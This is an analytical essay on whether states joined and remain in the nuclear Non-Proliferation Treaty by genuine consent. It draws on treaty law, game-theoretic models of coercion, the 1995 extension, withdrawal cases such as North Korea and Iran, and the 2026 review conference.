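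Germany is again debating whether it needs its own bomb, a question that, as Payne writes, was seemingly settled when it signed the NPT in 1969. A German bomb would violate the 1990 treaty on reunification as well as the NPT, so French protection is the easier course. A national bomb has much more support in South Korea. The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) reports a survey in which nearly 77 percent of respondents thought the country needed its own nuclear weapons programme. Respondents risk nothing by saying so, but a government that acted on that view could face sanctions and lose the alliance. Van Hooft does not expect several states to race for the bomb, partly because it would be hard to do so undetected. He thinks more of them will quietly make technical preparations. Allies in Europe and East Asia are already buying long-range conventional missiles.

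### What protectors owe their allies

If American protection fades, allies that went without the bomb in exchange for it will have a grievance against the United States, but not necessarily against the treaty. Germany made its NPT promise to every member, including Mexico and Senegal, which never offered to defend it. If the United States left NATO, it would not violate the NPT, and Germany would still be bound by its promise to the other members. The West German government saw this problem when it signed the treaty in 1969, and attached a statement that it assumed NATO would continue to ensure the country's security.

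Article X of the NPT allows an abandoned ally to withdraw lawfully. Losing nuclear protection could plausibly count as an extraordinary event that endangers the ally's supreme interests, and the treaty leaves that judgment to the withdrawing state. But the ally's neighbours would then face a new nuclear power despite having kept their own promises, and some of them might also withdraw.

The United States owes most to the allies it coerced. If an ally freely accepts protection in place of the bomb, the protector can say that the ally knew the risks. But American officials stopped South Korea and Taiwan from building their own nuclear weapons, so the United States cannot fairly treat protecting them as a favour to end when it becomes inconvenient. It owes such allies at least enough warning to strengthen their other defenses, and help in doing so. It did keep selling arms to Taiwan after ending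 their defense treaty, and it could give European allies time to organise French and British protection before it leaves. South Korea would be harder to compensate, because its nuclear-armed neighbours are North Korea, China and Russia, and no other friendly nuclear power has offered to replace the United States.

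## Whether states joined the treaty voluntarily

Another defense of the NPT is that it cannot be a form of apartheid because it binds only governments that agreed to it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they could build nuclear weapons without breaking it. However, Canada used a reactor sale to get South Korea to join, which makes it harder to argue that states joined voluntarily.

### What the law counts as coercion

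The law of treaties supports this defense. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, recognises two kinds of coercion that invalidate a state's consent. Article 51 covers coercion of the person who signs, "through acts or threats directed against him", as reprinted by AALCO, a legal advisory body of Asian and African governments. Article 52 voids a treaty obtained by threatening or using force against the state in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. Under these rules, a government that signs to keep a loan or a fuel contract has still consented, unlike one that signs to stop an illegal invasion.

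A group of developing countries wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure as well. They settled for a separate declaration, which condemns military, political and economic pressure on states to conclude treaties but does not void the resulting treaties. The conference ended in May 1969, while many of the same governments were deciding whether to ratify the NPT.

The narrow rule, under which economic pressure does not void consent, is designed to keep treaties stable. Strong states use their strength in almost every negotiation, so if economic pressure did void consent, governments could escape many trade agreements and debt settlements by complaining of it. But the rule is a poor measure of how freely a government signed.

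The Vienna Convention does not formally govern the NPT, because it applies only to treaties concluded after it entered into force. *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the United Nations' official record of the parties, gives that date as 27 January 1980. Lawyers generally regard the Convention's ban on treaties imposed by force as binding anyway, because it follows from the UN Charter.

Cuba may have come closer than any other state to joining under a threat of force. It refused the treaty for more than three decades, then joined it and several other nonproliferation agreements in autumn 2002. At the time, the United States was preparing to invade Iraq and had accused Cuba of running a secret biological weapons program. The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) that Cuba joined because it feared an American attack. Tom Sauer, reviewing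 the book in Craig, Amadae and colleagues (2024), *Roundtable Review 15-35*, sees no clear evidence of this. Gibbons replies that a government would be unlikely to record such a motive, and that Cuba also waived an exemption from inspections and held civil defense drills over the following months.

Her explanation is plausible, but it would not void Cuba's signature. Article 52 applies only if a threat was used to obtain a state's consent to the treaty, and a general fear of invasion is different from a demand to join or be attacked.

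### The price of a signature

How freely a state joined depends partly on what it would have lost by refusing. Verdier extends his game between two rivals by adding the nuclear powers, which he treats as a single actor. This actor offers a state a benefit a, such as technology or protection, if it joins, and threatens a penalty d if it refuses. As before, z is the influence a state gains over an unarmed rival and c is the cost of a bomb.

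If its rival joins, a state that also joins gets a. A state that refuses can arm alone, which brings z − c − d. It therefore joins if

a ≥ z − c − d.

This is called a participation constraint. If the rival refuses and arms, joining brings −z + a and refusing brings −c − d, which leads to the same condition. With z = 5 and c = 2, the smallest payment that will bring a state in, and what the state then gets, are:

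| Penalty for refusing (d) | Payment needed (a) | Result if the rival also joins | Result if the rival stays out and arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

In the bottom row, the state joins under threat of a penalty and receives no payment. Once it joins, the nuclear powers have no reason to carry out the penalty. A historian who looked only for payments and sanctions would find neither, and could not tell this state from one that never wanted a bomb. Verdier had to assume that the nuclear powers lose something by making threats, since otherwise they could frighten any state in his model into joining without payment.

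A state that joins under pressure can still gain from the treaty. Without it, both rivals would arm and each would get a payoff of −2. If both join, each gets 0, even if it joined out of fear. A state would do better only if it alone had the bomb, which its rival was unlikely to allow. Pressure on both rivals can therefore keep both from arming, an outcome each wanted but could not bring about alone.

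If the rival stays out, however, a state that joined for a payment of 3 ends up with −2, the same as in an arms race. A state that joined under threat does worse than that by the full amount of the penalty. Egypt ratified in 1981 although Israel remained outside the treaty. Egypt was receiving large amounts of American aid and hoped to buy power reactors, so it may have been closer to the top row than the bottom one.

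The condition can be rearranged as a + d ≥ z − c. Only the total of payment and penalty matters to the state's decision, so we cannot tell from a state's joining how much of each it faced. The difference matters for judging consent, because an offer is not a threat. A common test is whether refusing would leave the state worse off than before. Egypt had no power reactors, so the chance to buy some was an offer. Japan already relied on foreign suppliers, and Nicholas Miller, another of Gibbons's reviewers, notes that the United States and Canada implied that those supplies would be at risk if Japan did not ratify, which was a mild threat.

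States that join under threat are also less reliable members. Suppose inspectors miss 40 percent of cheaters, and the rival keeps its promise. A member that receives 3 for joining will comply if it would lose that payment and face a further penalty of 2 when caught. A member that joined only to avoid a penalty has no payment to lose, so the penalty for cheating must be 5. Verdier concludes that the harder the nuclear powers push reluctant states to join, the more severely they must threaten to punish violations.

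### Refusing supplies to states outside

The main penalty for staying out of the treaty was difficulty buying nuclear fuel and equipment. But the treaty let members sell to a state outside it if that state accepted inspection of the particular plant involved. The state could then keep its other plants closed to inspectors, which members could not do. According to Verdier, the United States and the Soviet Union, which together controlled the supply of nuclear fuel until 1977, closed this loophole by insisting on inspection of all the buyer's plants.

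This became harder once there were more sellers. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium, but France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build plants to enrich it or extract plutonium. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for thirteen years. The United States also made exceptions for strategic reasons. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Carter administration exempted India from sanctions, and the Reagan administration kept up military aid to Pakistan.

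Verdier finds that states ratified the NPT at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991. Then the nuclear suppliers began cooperating again and expanded their list of restricted exports. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, South Africa and several of South Africa's neighbours joined in the 1990s. Verdier writes that they mostly did so without any reward or threat beyond what the treaty contained or implied.

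The timing fits an effect of penalties, but it also fits other explanations. The suppliers' cooperation revived just as the Cold War ended, and Verdier had to drop his measure of the end of the Cold War to test the effect of the suppliers' quarrel. He therefore could not use his data to separate the two effects. Argentina and Brazil had also settled much of their rivalry by then, and South Africa's war in Angola was over. In the model's terms, z was falling for these states while d was rising, and either change would have made them more willing to join.

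Whether refusing to sell counts as coercion is debatable. A supplier has good reason not to sell a plutonium plant to a government that insists on its right to build bombs. The refusal is more coercive when every supplier takes part and the buyer already depends on them. India had enough scientists and industry to manage outside the treaty, though it was shut out of most nuclear trade until suppliers granted it an exception in 2008. A smaller country with one imported reactor could not have refused to join so easily.

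Nuclear suppliers still attach conditions to trade with members. Gibbons (2021) reports that the United States and its allies largely require their customers to accept the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections, although it is formally voluntary. Russia has done less to support the protocol through trade policy. A government that objects to it therefore has some chance of finding another seller, so its consent is freer, but this also weakens inspections.

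### The states that cost little and the states left out

A treaty offers every state the same terms, which makes it simple but expensive. Suppose three states would join for payments of 1, 2 and 3. To attract all three with a treaty, the nuclear powers would have to pay each of them 3, or 9 in total. Separate deals would cost only 6, but the nuclear powers would have to negotiate each one. Verdier argues that they therefore used the treaty alone for states that were easy to satisfy, and added separate rewards and threats for those that wanted more.

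He divides states into three groups. Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal, Morocco and Sweden joined on the treaty's own terms. All but Sweden would probably have settled for less, since they were at peace with their neighbours and signing gave them access to American fuel for research reactors. The second group, which needed something extra to join, includes most of the allies of both superpowers, as well as Egypt, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The third group consists of India, Israel and Pakistan, along with states that held out for decades, such as Argentina and Brazil. The nuclear powers were unwilling to give these states what they required to join, and penalised them for refusing.

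On Verdier's account, India's refusal to sign is weaker evidence that states chose freely than it first appears. Nobody forced India to sign, but the nuclear powers had decided that the drawbacks of meeting India's terms were too great. India wanted them to disarm, and Verdier argues that serious disarmament would have weakened the protection that kept other states from wanting the bomb.

He tested the theory by estimating how quickly countries ratified the treaty. His data covered 157 countries, 151 of which had ratified by the end of the period. Countries in a lasting rivalry, with at least six military disputes in twenty years, ratified at a rate 41 percent lower than similar countries without such a rivalry. A defense guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71 percent. Larger and richer countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, were slower to join. American aid made very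 little difference.

The estimate for guarantees excludes the Rio Pact, the defense treaty between the United States and much of Latin America. Rio Pact members ratified the NPT more slowly than other countries, and Verdier has no real explanation for this. Latin American governments may have felt less need for the NPT because they had already negotiated their own treaty against nuclear weapons in 1967.

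These results fit the theory that reluctant states needed more to bring them in. They do not show how freely those states joined, because a guarantee that Verdier's analysis counts as an incentive can also put pressure on a state, as it did on West Germany. Verdier also finds that the number of states already in the treaty had no noticeable effect on whether others joined. If Kaplow is right that growing membership did attract states, some governments joined because they trusted the other members, and so consented more freely than they would have under a superpower's threat.

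### Why willing members needed others to be coerced

Scholars used to explain the treaty either as a grand bargain that most states accepted because it served them, or as a cartel that the nuclear powers ran to protect their monopoly. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the two explanations depend on each other. A few states would have wanted the bomb whatever the rest did, and their weapons would have undone the bargain for their neighbours. The superpowers were able to coerce those few only because most states complied willingly.

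The superpowers also had to act together. If only one had punished a state for seeking the bomb, it would have borne the whole burden, and its rival could have taken advantage. France and China had already become harder for their superpower allies to manage after getting nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman support the theory with the history of the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

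Leopoldo Nuti, a historian writing in the forum by Maddux and Macdonald, doubts that trouble with allies explains the change in superpower policy. He gives more weight to the growth of the Soviet arsenal, which had made the United States vulnerable, and to Moscow's worries about West Germany. He sees stopping the spread of nuclear weapons as part of a wider effort to stabilise the Cold War. His disagreement is about why the superpowers cooperated, and it leaves the rest of the theory largely intact.

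If Coe and Vaynman are right, defenders cannot neatly separate the willing members from the coerced ones. Sweden, which feared a German bomb, chose freely to join, but joining was attractive partly because the United States was pressuring West Germany. The willing members also benefited from the coercion, and many wanted it to succeed.

The superpowers are now less able to apply such pressure together. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, writes that their cooperation has broken down as competition between them has grown, and that Russia and China now oppose sanctions they once supported. Weaker pressure makes states' consent freer, but it also gives willing members less confidence that others will keep their promises.

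### American persuasion in private

Gibbons thinks the United States played the central role in getting states to join the treaty and rarely needed coercion to do it. She sorts states by how closely they were tied to the US-led international order. Those with the closest ties usually joined after ordinary diplomacy. Others needed material rewards or a personal appeal from the president, and hostile states faced coercion, which often failed. In her book's chapter *Slow but Successful US Promotion of the NPT*, she finds that American diplomacy was decisive in bringing Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba into the treaty. American officials began promoting the treaty abroad before they had a complete draft.

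Miller reads the same evidence and sees a good deal of coercion, even of friendly states. Pressure was important in Indonesia's decision, and American officials threatened Egypt and South Africa and hinted at a threat to Japan. He also doubts that a personal appeal from an American president is free of threat, since the other government must wonder how refusing would affect its relations with Washington. In her reply, Gibbons largely accepts this. She suggests that the United States reserved public coercion for hostile states and those with weak ties to it, and pressured its friends in private.

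Her concession matters because private pressure leaves little public trace, as in the bottom row of the table. But the amount of pressure matters too. Gibbons thinks a strong request from President Nixon, who was on good terms with Indonesia but had little interest in the treaty, might have persuaded Indonesia to ratify before 1979. If a request would have been enough, Indonesia was probably not giving up something it badly wanted. Stopping South Korea's weapons programme took much heavier pressure.

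American influence may also look larger than it was. Michal Onderco, another reviewer, notes that Gibbons relies mainly on American archives and often lacks the views of the governments Washington tried to persuade. Officials who have spent months lobbying a foreign government are likely to credit their own efforts when it signs. Kaplow's finding that American pressure does not explain changes in membership well is another reason for caution. In *The End of Inhibition*, Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) nevertheless agree that Washington has coerced allies as well as adversaries, though they think its methods are becoming less effective.

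### What consent does to the charge of apartheid

Most members seem to have joined freely. Only a few dozen states ever explored getting a nuclear weapon, and for most of the others, such as Ireland and Senegal, joining meant forgoing a weapon they had no plans to get. Some may have signed under mild pressure, but they had little to lose.

Allies such as Belgium and Australia are better described as induced to join, since American protection made it easier for them to do without a bomb, although most of them already had that protection. Kazakhstan and Belarus received money and other help. Ukraine received inducements too, but an essay in American Affairs describes how two American administrations also pressed it to hand its Soviet weapons to Russia. Ukraine's consent was legally valid, but Russia did not keep the promises it made in return.

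The clearest cases of pressure are South Korea and, less severely, Japan and Indonesia. Cuba possibly belongs with them, and the Soviet Union's eastern European allies probably do. Czechoslovakia signed the treaty in July 1968 and ratified it a year later, while Soviet troops occupied the country. Verdier counts Soviet protection as what these allies got in exchange for going without the bomb, but it is hard to call the exchange voluntary when the Soviet Union would not let them leave its alliance.

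Black South Africans had no such range of choices under apartheid. The government did not ask them whether they accepted segregation, and no one could avoid it by declining to sign. The word "apartheid" is therefore wrong as a description of how most states joined the NPT. It is less obviously wrong for governments that depended heavily on a superpower, because South Africa also obtained agreements of a sort from governments that relied on it for money. Four Black "homelands" accepted a nominal independence that no other country recognised, and their signatures did little to make the system legitimate.

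A government can also choose freely whether to join the treaty and still object that other states had an option it lacked. Because of the treaty's cut-off date, India could only join without the bomb or stay out, whereas China could join and keep its bomb. The defense from consent answers the complaint that the great powers forced the treaty on everyone, but not this objection.

A government's signature may also be weak evidence of what its people want. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, after dismantling its bombs, when apartheid's victims, most of the population, still could not vote. They could not elect a government to reconsider that decision until 1994, and the one they elected stayed in the treaty.

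## Whether near-universal membership shows consent

Defenders of the NPT often argue that its members consent to its terms, including the two classes of states, and that the comparison with apartheid therefore fails. They reason that nearly every state chose to join and could leave but has not. About 190 states belong, more than to any other nuclear arms control treaty, and only one has ever announced that it was leaving. South Africa stayed in the treaty under the government its people elected in 1994.

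### How the treaty gained its members

The UN General Assembly commended the finished text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and France, India, Argentina and Brazil were among those that abstained. The vote did not commit any state to joining. Israel and Pakistan voted in favour but have never joined, while all four opponents eventually joined, and Cuba was the last of them to do so.

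Sixty-two states signed the NPT on 1 July 1968, the first day they could. Of these, Ireland ratified it that same day, but Colombia did not ratify it until 1986. Kuwait signed that August and took 21 years to ratify. About fifty states joined in the 1990s, about twenty of them new states created by the break-up of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. South Africa joined in 1991, China and France in 1992, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

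China and France joined as nuclear-weapon states and gave up no weapons, so their signatures are no evidence that anyone accepts being in the lower class. Argentina and Brazil are better evidence, because both had long called the treaty discriminatory and had the scientists and industry to stay out. Scheinman (2021) writes that they gave up their presumed weapons programmes after moving from military to civilian rule. But their signatures don't show whether their new governments came to think the treaty fair or decided that staying outside was too great a disadvantage now that suppliers were refusing to sell to non-members.

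The total also overstates how many governments weighed the treaty for themselves. Twenty-one members, including Fiji, Suriname and Slovenia, joined by succession, taking over the membership of a colonial power or of a state that had broken up. They could have declined, but continuing an existing commitment takes less thought than making a new one. Membership is less universal if we count people instead of states, since more than a fifth of the world's population lives outside the treaty, mostly in India and Pakistan.

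### The extension of 1995

Most members joined a treaty that was due for renewal after twenty-five years. A majority of all members would then decide whether to extend it indefinitely, for one further period or for a series of periods, and the decision would bind the other members.

The conference opened in New York in April 1995, with 175 of the 178 members taking part. The United States and its allies, along with Russia, wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred renewals every twenty-five years, which would have given them regular chances to demand progress on disarmament. The two sides also disagreed about whether a vote should be secret, which mattered because the United States had lobbied hard and some governments might have voted differently if it could not see their votes.

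Canada settled the outcome by collecting signatures for a resolution in favour of indefinite extension. More than a hundred states had sponsored it by early May, and 90 were enough for a majority. Jayantha Dhanapala, the conference's president, then put together a package that the other states could accept, building on a South African proposal to attach principles to the extension. The conference adopted the package on 11 May without a vote. The decision stated only that a majority existed for indefinite extension, so a government could let it pass without saying that it agreed. Malaysia, Nigeria, Iran and several Arab states said afterwards that they were unhappy with it.

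In return for making the treaty permanent in 1995, the nuclear-weapon states accepted a list of aims that included completing a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, starting talks to end the production of material for weapons, and making "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. The members also agreed to review the treaty more thoroughly every five years. The Arab states, which objected to Israel's arsenal, got a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, sponsored by the United States, Russia and Britain. The 2015 review conference ended without agreement because of a dispute over a conference on that zone.

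The lack of a vote is poor evidence that the opponents agreed with the decision, because they had already lost. The majority could abolish the renewal date without them, so they could only choose between a permanent treaty with promises attached and one without, and they sensibly took the promises. Every member had accepted majority rule on this question when it joined, so this was not the coercion that Singh alleged.

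Only thirteen of today's members, including Brazil and Chile, joined after the 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely. Their accession is evidence that they could accept a permanent treaty. For the other members, the argument that they still consent rests on their not having left.

### Whether members can leave

The idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory is usually traced to John Locke. But staying is evidence of consent only if leaving is a tolerable option. David Hume objected in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language has no real choice to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man carried on board a ship while asleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's authority just because he could jump into the sea.

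Article X of the NPT allows members to leave if they judge that their supreme interests are in danger. As Flatoff (2026) explains in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, a departing member must give three months' notice and describe the extraordinary events, related to the treaty's subject, that led to its decision. Unfairness is not a listed reason, so a government whose only objection is to the two classes would have to present that objection as a threat to its supreme interests. The notice goes to the other members and to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states are the permanent members and can each veto the Council's response.

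North Korea is the only state to have used the treaty's withdrawal clause. It joined in 1985 and gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA found that it was violating its inspection agreement. It suspended the notice that June, one day before it would have taken effect, as part of negotiations with the United States. In January 2003 it declared the suspension over and said it needed to wait only one more day. Flatoff calls this withdrawal illegal because North Korea did not give proper notice. The members have never agreed on whether it was valid, so some lists have 191 members and others 190. After North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, the Security Council demanded that it return to the treaty and imposed sanctions. The sanctions were a response to the test, so they do not show what would happen to a state that left but did not build a bomb.

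Iran has been threatening to leave the NPT since Israel attacked it in June 2025. Three days after the attack began, Iran's foreign ministry said that parliament was preparing a withdrawal bill (Reuters' *Iran foreign ministry says parliament is preparing bill to leave NPT*, 2025). Parliament first voted only to suspend cooperation with nuclear inspectors, with 221 of the 223 members present in favor (JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2025). That September, when UN sanctions returned over Iran's breaches of its 2015 nuclear agreement, a parliamentary committee drafted a withdrawal bill (Adnkronos' *Iran, Parliament takes first steps for NPT withdrawal*, 2025).

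Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a month later a member of parliament introduced a new withdrawal bill. Flatoff quotes the committee's spokesman as saying that the treaty "has had no benefit for us". Yet Iran took part in that spring's review conference and submitted five working papers to it. In September the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said Iran had not decided whether to leave and that its decision would depend on American behaviour (Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). He suggested in Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) that another attack could lead Iran to withdraw. In late November the chairman of parliament's national security committee said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided on it, according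 to *Fars* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta. Iran was still a member at the start of December 2026.

Iran's continued membership clearly doesn't show that it approves of the treaty. Its officials have threatened to leave for eighteen months, and Iran seems to stay because the threat is useful in bargaining and leaving is dangerous. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told the German broadcaster DW that other countries would almost certainly take a withdrawal as a signal of Iran's intentions. If leaving looks like a decision to build a bomb, it may provoke the attack that the bomb was meant to deter. A state that didn't want a bomb and left only to protest against inequality would face the same suspicion.

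How strongly a state's membership in the NPT shows consent depends on what it would risk by leaving. For Iran, leaving could mean war. Ireland would probably lose its suppliers' goodwill and puzzle friendly governments, but it would not be attacked. Ireland therefore has a real option to leave, as do most other members with no enemies and little nuclear industry, so their staying is some evidence of consent. That evidence is weakest for the states whose consent is most in doubt, those that might want a bomb and have reason to fear what would follow if they left.

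### How a state can join willingly and still lose

Defenders also assume that a state would not join voluntarily unless it expected to benefit. But the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation* (1999) that some states rationally join an arrangement even though they expect to be worse off than they were before it existed. They join because a powerful group can go ahead without them, and the old situation is no longer available once it does. Gruber calls this ability go-it-alone power.

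Suppose a country can buy reactors and fuel freely, a situation with a value of 0. The main suppliers then form a club and sell only to its members. Membership brings inspections and restrictions worth −1, while an outsider can no longer buy anything and gets −4. The country joins because −1 is better than −4, and it stays for the same reason. Nobody threatened it with force, and it may have negotiated the terms of its entry, but it is still worse off by 1 than before the club existed. Its membership shows that it prefers being in the club to being outside it, but not that it prefers the club to the earlier free trade.

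Gruber developed the theory with economic cases. In *Ruling the World*, he applied it to Europe's monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement, and argued that the losers stay because many of the winners would keep benefiting even if the losers left. His later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, describes the architects of Europe's monetary regime as able to remove the earlier status quo.

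The theory fits the nuclear trade fairly well, because suppliers could restrict their sales without the agreement of any particular buyer. Brazil may be the best example of a loser in Gruber's sense. It had already settled its nuclear rivalry with Argentina through their joint inspection agency, so the NPT added little to its security. But it had ambitious plans for nuclear energy, and its position outside the treaty was getting worse as suppliers tightened their rules. By 1998 it could no longer choose the terms it had enjoyed in the 1970s.

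The theory fits the security side of the treaty much less well. The main benefit was fewer nuclear states, and the nuclear powers could not get it without the states that might build a bomb. They needed West Germany and Japan to join, which gave those governments some bargaining power. The situation before the treaty was also not very attractive for states with dangerous neighbours. In the earlier game, two rivals each get −2 when both arm. If the treaty stops both from arming, and inspections and restrictions lower each one's payoff by 1, each ends up with −1 instead. Gruber's argument therefore shows that we have to examine what each state gained and gave up, rather than infer it from membership, but it does not show that most members lost.

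### Whether consent by governments is enough

Even if every government had joined the treaty freely and gained from it, their consent might not make it legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define a legitimate institution as one with the right to rule. Such an institution is justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and those subject to the rules have moral reasons to follow them or at least not to interfere. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that an institution has this right simply because states created it by the proper legal procedure.

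Their first objection is that many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. Such governments lack legitimacy themselves, so their consent cannot give it to an institution. This applies to a good part of the NPT's membership. The states that signed on the first day included Haiti under François Duvalier, Iran under the shah and most of the Soviet bloc. Their signatures don't show what Haitians or Poles thought about dividing the world into two classes.

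Buchanan and Keohane also doubt the consent of weak democracies. They call a weak state's participation in the World Trade Organization "hardly voluntary" because staying out would be so costly. A country with no reactors would lose less by staying out of the NPT, so the objection is weaker for many of the treaty's members. It applies better to a democracy that depends on imported nuclear fuel. They add that the chain from voters to an international institution is so long that the public has little influence on its decisions. This point applies to the NPT too, since safeguards agreements have decided few elections in any country.

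However, they do not think every state must consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto over valuable institutions. They think an institution is presumptively illegitimate without the ongoing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights, and they suggest that governments might show this consent by periodically reaffirming the founding treaty. The NPT originally provided for one such occasion, in 1995, when the members made the treaty permanent. The review conferences are a weak substitute, because the treaty continues whatever happens at them.

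The rest of their standard is more favorable to the NPT. An institution need not be fully just, since people disagree about justice and progress towards it needs working institutions. But it must avoid persistent serious injustices, provide benefits that would be lost without it, and largely follow its own stated procedures and goals. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, similarly argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if nobody agreed to them in free and fair conditions. A defender can therefore accept the case against consent and still call the treaty legitimate. The argument then depends on whether the treaty prevents proliferation and its members keep their promises, and the number of members adds little support.

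### Protest by states that stay

Members' behaviour inside the treaty is better evidence of their views than membership itself, and many have protested for fifty years. Egeland (2017), in *The Road to Prohibition*, found three periods in which states created or reformed institutions for discussing disarmament: 1975 to 1978, 1991 to 1999, and 2013 to 2017. Each followed a crisis in which states without nuclear weapons questioned the legitimacy of the nuclear order. The first period led to a special session of the General Assembly on disarmament, the second included a request for the International Court of Justice's opinion on nuclear weapons, and the third ended with the nuclear ban treaty.

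These institutions achieved little disarmament. According to Egeland, no state has ever dismantled a warhead as a direct result of multilateral negotiations. He argues that non-nuclear states kept creating such institutions because they wanted to be recognised as equals and would not accept permanent legal subordination. The institutions gave them a place to resist, but taking part made the unequal order seem more acceptable and so helped to stabilise it.

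If Egeland is right, we cannot take active participation in NPT diplomacy as a sign that members approve of the treaty's two classes. His theory is hard to test, though, because it can explain almost any behaviour: protest counts as resistance to the hierarchy, and calm counts as evidence that the new forum has reconciled states to it. Some of the calm may have a simpler explanation, which is that governments got things they wanted. The 1990s also brought large cuts in American and Russian arsenals and the signing of a test ban.

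If resentment were building up, we might expect the two classes to sound less and less alike. Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, tested this with the statements that countries make at review conferences. They used Wordfish, a method that political scientists developed to place parties on a scale by the words in their manifestos. It assumes that the number of times state i uses word j depends on its position θᵢ:

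log(expected count) = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ

Here αᵢ adjusts for the length of the state's statement, ψⱼ for how common the word is, and βⱼ for how strongly the word separates one end of the scale from the other. If β for "disarmament" were 0.5, a state at +1 would use the word about 2.7 times as often as a state at −1 in a statement of the same length. The computer estimates all these values from the word counts, and the researchers then interpret the scale, which they take here to run from non-proliferation to disarmament.

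Barnum and Lo found little evidence that disagreement between the nuclear-weapon states and the other members had increased. This counts against claims that growing disagreement will soon make the treaty collapse, but it does not show that members are content, since two groups that disagreed as sharply in 1975 as they do now would produce the same result. Diplomats also tend to reuse old language, which could hide a change in their governments' private views. The study predates the failed conferences of 2022 and 2026.

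The ban treaty is clearer evidence of what non-nuclear states want. On 7 July 2017, 122 states, almost two-thirds of the NPT's membership, voted to adopt it. It forbids nuclear weapons to all its members, and Egeland calls it a "legal negation of nuclear hierarchy". More than seventy states have joined, and almost none of them has abandoned, or tried to abandon, the NPT's ban on new nuclear states. The ban treaty's preamble describes the NPT as the cornerstone of the effort against nuclear weapons. These governments evidently want to keep the prohibition that binds them and extend it to the nuclear states.

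Voting for the ban treaty demanded fairly little, since states without nuclear weapons gave up nothing new and no nuclear-armed state took part. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) notes that none had joined when the treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026. But many of its supporters had already renounced the bomb on equal terms with their neighbours, in the treaties that made Latin America and Africa nuclear-weapon-free zones. *Regional socialization and disarmament preferences*, an analysis of statements at the ban treaty's meetings in 2022 and 2023, found that belonging to such a zone significantly affected a state's position. This makes it hard to dismiss their objection to the two classes as a cover for wanting the bomb.

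### The 2026 review conference

The NPT review conference that spring ended without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how the draft shrank from 13 pages to 8 over four weeks. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because he saw no agreement. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia, China and Iran also blocked his proposal for a purely procedural agreement to strengthen future reviews (Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026).

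The failure is weaker evidence of dissent than it looks, because the conference works by consensus and a single state can prevent agreement. If each of the 130 states that attended had an independent 1 percent chance of finding the final text unacceptable, all of them would accept it only 27 percent of the time (0.99^130), and three conferences in a row would fail about 39 percent of the time. This is only an illustration, since real governments consult each other and vote in blocs. Flatoff and Kimball report that members repeatedly expressed general support for the treaty in 2026.

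In negotiating the rest of the draft, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together, despite their quarrels, to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals or their reliance on them. The other members won one argument, when a large majority defeated an American attempt to delete support for the test ban treaty. But the final draft asked the five only for "constructive dialogue", not for a return to negotiations. Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, complained that only the non-nuclear states had been flexible. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, adds that the document would have formally reaffirmed support for the NPT and the promises of 1995. The members thus missed a chance to renew their consent in the way Buchanan and Keohane have in mind, though few of them had refused to do so.

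Attendance may be a more worrying sign than the missing document. About two-thirds of the members, 130 states, came to New York, compared with almost all of them in 1995. European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* reports that delegations were smaller and less senior than usual and that only four countries sent a minister. Small countries may have lacked the money or had more urgent business. Still, a government that no longer sends anyone is neither protesting nor endorsing, which makes it harder to say that it consents to anything beyond remaining a member.

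### Endorsement, acceptance or lack of alternatives

A state may be a member because it likes the treaty as it is, because it would prefer an equal treaty but thinks this one better than none, or because it would rather have no treaty but leaving is too dangerous. The total of 190 members includes all three kinds of state, so we can't tell from it how many there are of each.

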